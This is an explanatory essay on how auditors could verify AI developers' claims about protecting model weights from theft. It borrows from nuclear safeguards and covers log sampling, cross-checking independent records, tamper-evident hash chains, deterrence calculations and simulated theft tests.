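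A smaller boundary works better, as it does in a nuclear plant. If the machines that hold the weights sit in a separate enclosure that sends out only 50 gigabytes of text a day, a 1% error is half a gigabyte a day. A thief who stayed within that error would need more than ten years to remove the whole model, though compressing the weights would shorten this. Scher and Thiergart suggest a similar way to keep track of every running copy of a model, which is to use strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre and to monitor that data centre closely. But a traffic balance can't detect weights carried out on a drive.

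### The developer as suspect and victim

Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect cheating by the state that writes the declaration. An AI developer may also cheat, for instance by not telling its customers that model weights were stolen. But a thief may also have deceived the developer, which could then unknowingly hand over an inaccurate log.

An access log can fail to reveal the theft of model weights. A thief who steals an engineer's password will appear in the log as the engineer. One who gains control of an administrator's account may be able to stop the logging or delete entries. Another may find an old copy of the weights on a server that kept no log.

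The developer has a reason to cooperate that Iraq and North Korea lacked, because it wants to know whether someone has stolen its model weights. It may welcome a reviewer who looks for intruders. If the reviewer finds one, the developer may become less willing to help, because it then has to weigh the benefit of a full investigation against the customers it could lose if the theft became public.

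A company also differs from a state in what others can make it do. No treaty binds it, and its auditor has only a contract. But a company can't keep auditors out with soldiers, as Iraq did, and it has to obey the courts where it does business. A legislature could therefore give auditors a right of access that is easier to enforce than the IAEA's was in North Korea, though none has yet done so.

### One important entry in a million

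In a hypothetical audit, a developer reports that its systems recorded 1,000,000 accesses to the weights last year and that all complied with its rules, but exactly one of the log entries records a theft. The reviewer may ask to see some of the raw entries.

A thief can get the whole model in one access, so the log may contain only one bad entry. Under the IAEA's sampling rule, a reviewer who wants a 90% chance of including that entry has to check 90% of the log, or 900,000 entries. At one minute each, this would take one person about eight years. In the plutonium store, 88 checks out of 200 were enough for the same confidence, because a diverter had to empty four cans to get enough for a bomb.

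Sampling becomes much more useful when the reviewer is looking for a habit and not a single event.

| Entries that break the rules, out of 1,000,000 | Random checks for a 90% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 900,000 |
| 10 | about 206,000 |
| 100 | about 23,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 10,000 | about 230 |

A reviewer can expect to discover in about an afternoon that staff skip the approval rule once in every hundred accesses, but will almost certainly miss a single violation.

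Log entries are easier to check than cans of plutonium because a computer can read all of them in minutes. A reviewer with the full raw log therefore doesn't have to sample. Suppose the log contains 990,000 routine reads by the machines that run the model for customers, 9,700 small reads by researchers, and 300 copies of more than 100 gigabytes. If nine of those copies have no approval on file, the reviewer can investigate all nine and still have time to check some of the approved copies.

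A search like this finds only the patterns the reviewer looks for, so it would miss a thief who took the 1.9 terabytes in 95 pieces of 20 gigabytes, each below the 100-gigabyte limit. The reviewer should also add up the data by account and by destination. A thief who had taken over one of the machines that serve customers would be even harder to spot, because that machine's reads would look like the 990,000 routine ones.

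### Working back from other records

A reviewer who reads all 1,000,000 entries in the weight-access log still can't find a theft that the log omits. To check for omissions, the reviewer has to start from another system that records events when someone copies a large file, and look for the matching entry in the log. This tests whether the log is complete, whereas the usual check, which traces a log entry back to its approval, tests whether the log is correct.

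| Record | Who might keep it | Trace of a copy | Why there might be no trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A cloud company | A read of 1.9 terabytes from the disks | The thief copied a backup stored elsewhere |
| Network | The supplier of the connection | A large transfer between two machines | The thief carried out a drive |
| Key use | A separate service that holds the encryption keys | The release of a key to a machine | The machine had already decrypted the weights |
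| Building entry | A guard company | A badge and a face at the door | The thief worked from another country |

Suppose the key service in the invented audit released keys for the weights 31,400 times last year, but the weight-access log contains only 31,399 matching entries. The unmatched release went to a machine called backup-06 at 3:12 a.m. on 14 August. This machine is not on the developer's list of machines that hold weights. Network records show 1.9 terabytes moving to backup-06 over the next 25 minutes.

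The reviewer asks the developer about the machine, and the surprised staff find that an engineer who has since left set up the backup as a precaution and never connected it to the log. The reviewer can check this innocent explanation against the engineer's old messages. But the developer now knows that a full copy of its best model has sat unmonitored for months. Its declaration was incomplete, though nobody lied. The weight-access log can't show whether anyone copied the weights from backup-06 during that time, so the reviewer has to repeat the exercise with the machine's storage and network records.

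These records are useful only if different people control them. A thief with a 50% chance of erasing the evidence from each of four separately run systems would have about a 6% chance of erasing it from all four, but that chance would be 50% if one administrator's account controlled them all. Similarly, South Africa's operating records were convincing because plant workers had written them long before anyone planned to show them to inspectors.

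The records also have to be kept long enough for a reviewer to use them. A reviewer who arrives in December can't investigate a theft that happened in March if the network team deletes its records after 90 days. The cost of storage doesn't justify deleting them this early. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data a large AI model processes would add only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, and access records are far smaller.

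People are another independent source. Baker studied four states where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In three of them, the agency started mainly because of tips from intelligence services, and in the fourth, Iraq, it had special powers from the Security Council. Its ordinary procedures were not the main trigger in any of the four. A private auditor will rarely get tips from intelligence services but may get them from employees.

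Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the European Union already extends its whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the AI Act. Wasil and colleagues describe an American programme under which people who report financial fraud receive 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. In one case, three people shared $83 million. An employee can reveal a forgotten server or an alarm that a manager switched off, but cannot report an outsider's break-in that nobody noticed.

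### What a tamper-evident log proves

Reviewers also need to know that the log they read is the one the systems wrote. They can check this with a tamper-evident log, which uses a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from data. If anyone changes even one letter of the data, the hash changes completely.

Each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the hash before it:

hash of entry n = H(hash of entry n − 1, entry n)

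H stands for the calculation. If someone alters entry 500,000, its hash changes, and so does the hash of every later entry, up to entry 1,000,000. An administrator could alter the entry and then recalculate the half million hashes after it, which would take seconds. To make this detectable, the developer sends the latest hash to the reviewer every hour. The reviewer can later read the log at the developer's office, recalculate the chain and compare the results with the hashes received during the year. If they match, nobody has changed, removed or reordered any entry since the developer sent the hash that covers it.

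The hourly hashes reveal nothing about the contents of the log, so the developer can send them without giving up secrets. A variant called a Merkle tree combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one is left. The developer can then prove that one entry out of a million belongs to the log by showing the reviewer that entry and 20 hashes. The reviewer can pick entry numbers at random and be sure that the developer has not replaced those entries with more favorable ones.

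However, the chain protects only what someone wrote into it. It leaves several things open:

- An entry may have been false from the beginning, for instance because a thief was using an engineer's account.
- Someone with control of the log can alter an entry before the next hourly hash goes out.
- A machine that never sends entries to the log leaves no break in the chain.

Reviewers can reduce the last problem by having every known machine write an entry each minute, even when nothing happens. If a machine stops logging for three hours, 180 entries are missing. This works only for machines on the reviewer's list, so it would not have exposed backup-06. The IAEA's seals have a similar limit, which is why inspectors also examine the container.

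### When misreporting does not pay

Some developers may be tempted to hide a problem they know about. A reviewer can deter them without being certain to catch them, as long as the penalty is large enough.

Let g be what the developer gains if it misreports and gets away with it, c what it loses if the reviewer catches it, and p the probability of that happening. Compared with an honest report, misreporting brings an average return of

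(1 − p) × g − p × c

This is negative, and honesty pays better, when

p > g / (g + c)

Suppose a developer could keep a $20 million contract by hiding an unapproved copy of a model's weights. If being caught would cost it the contract and another $180 million in business, hiding the copy would lose money on average once the chance of detection exceeded 10%. If the additional loss were only $1 million, the maximum civil penalty for one violation of California's SB 53, the chance of detection would have to exceed 95%.

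Deterrence can therefore require far less checking than discovery does. In the log with a million entries, 100,000 random checks have a 10% chance of including the one bad entry. They would probably miss a theft, but a few more checks would be enough to deter the lie in the $180 million case.

The formula assumes that the developer knows p and thinks only about average returns. Baker expects states to recognise a weak verification system, because experts examine such systems closely, and to be less deterred by it. The same is probably true of a developer, whose staff know better than any reviewer which records the audit leaves out.

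The condition also doesn't cover a developer that honestly doesn't know about a theft. That developer hasn't chosen to hide anything, so no penalty for lying could have changed its report. A heavy penalty might even discourage the developer from looking for thefts, since it can't knowingly misreport something it has never investigated. Penalties for failing to keep records or follow up alarms would avoid this problem, especially if a developer that reported its own mistakes were treated more leniently. The developer's penalty does not affect the thief's decision to steal.

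### Matching claims to access

The access reviewers need depends on the claim they are testing. As with the centrifuge plants, they can start from the violation they want to rule out and ask which observations would reveal it. The table lists the least access reviewers would need to test some typical claims about weights.

| The developer's claim | Least access that could test it | What could still go wrong |
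|---|---|---|
| "Our rules require a second person to approve every copy." | A developer-prepared summary, with the written rules | Staff may ignore the rules |
| "Staff normally follow the approval rule." | Raw entries that the reviewer picks at random | The sample will probably miss a rare exception |
| "Every copy in last year's log had approval." | The full raw log, read on site | The log may be incomplete |
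| "The log includes every copy." | Independent records of storage, network, key use and building entry | A thief may have avoided or altered all of them |
| "Our alarms would stop someone from copying the weights." | Live tests of the controls | A real thief may use a method nobody tested |

A summary is enough to compare a developer's current statements with its rules and earlier statements, but it can't show what happened. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an agreement that relies on such statements can fail. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons until defectors exposed the programme.

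The developer can provide the first three kinds of access without letting any log leave its offices. Random samples of logs fit AAL-2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale of AI Assurance Levels. An auditor who wanted to follow independent records wherever they led would need access closer to AAL-3.

In a live test, the reviewer simulates a theft with the agreement of one or two executives. The reviewer uses an ordinary engineer's account at night to copy a 1.9-terabyte file of random numbers. The file is stored and protected exactly like the weights, so nobody outside the company has to touch the real ones. The reviewer then checks how much of the file gets out, how long the security team takes to react and whether the copy appears in the log.

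Such tests are also one of the few ways to measure how complete the log is, because the reviewer knows what should be in it. If the log missed one copy in ten, the chance of it recording all of 30 test copies would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. Recording all 30 is good evidence that the log misses fewer than one copy in ten, at least for the kinds of copying the reviewer tried.

The table has no row for the claim that nobody has ever stolen the weights. Even a reviewer with every kind of access could say only that they found no indication of theft. Similarly, the most the IAEA says about undeclared nuclear work in a country as a whole is that it found no indication of any.

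Reviewers can begin with modest access and ask for more when they find a discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest a similar order for AI treaties, in which the verifier first asks for an explanation, then checks the suspicious area more intensively, and then requests more intrusive access than the rules normally allow. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the other side switch off some of its computers during the investigation. A security reviewer who found an unexplained key release could likewise ask about it, then pull every record for the machine involved, and then examine the machine itself.

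The developer should agree to these steps in the contract, before anyone suspects a problem. North Korea had formally accepted special inspections, but the IAEA first tried to use that power there when the country apparently had something to hide. A developer that has just discovered an unexplained copy of its weights will also be less willing to negotiate new rights for its auditor. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends starting with a limited system that can expand. For weights, the first audit could use random samples, while hourly hashing and long-term storage of the independent records could begin on the first day, because later reviewers can't recover records that weren't kept.
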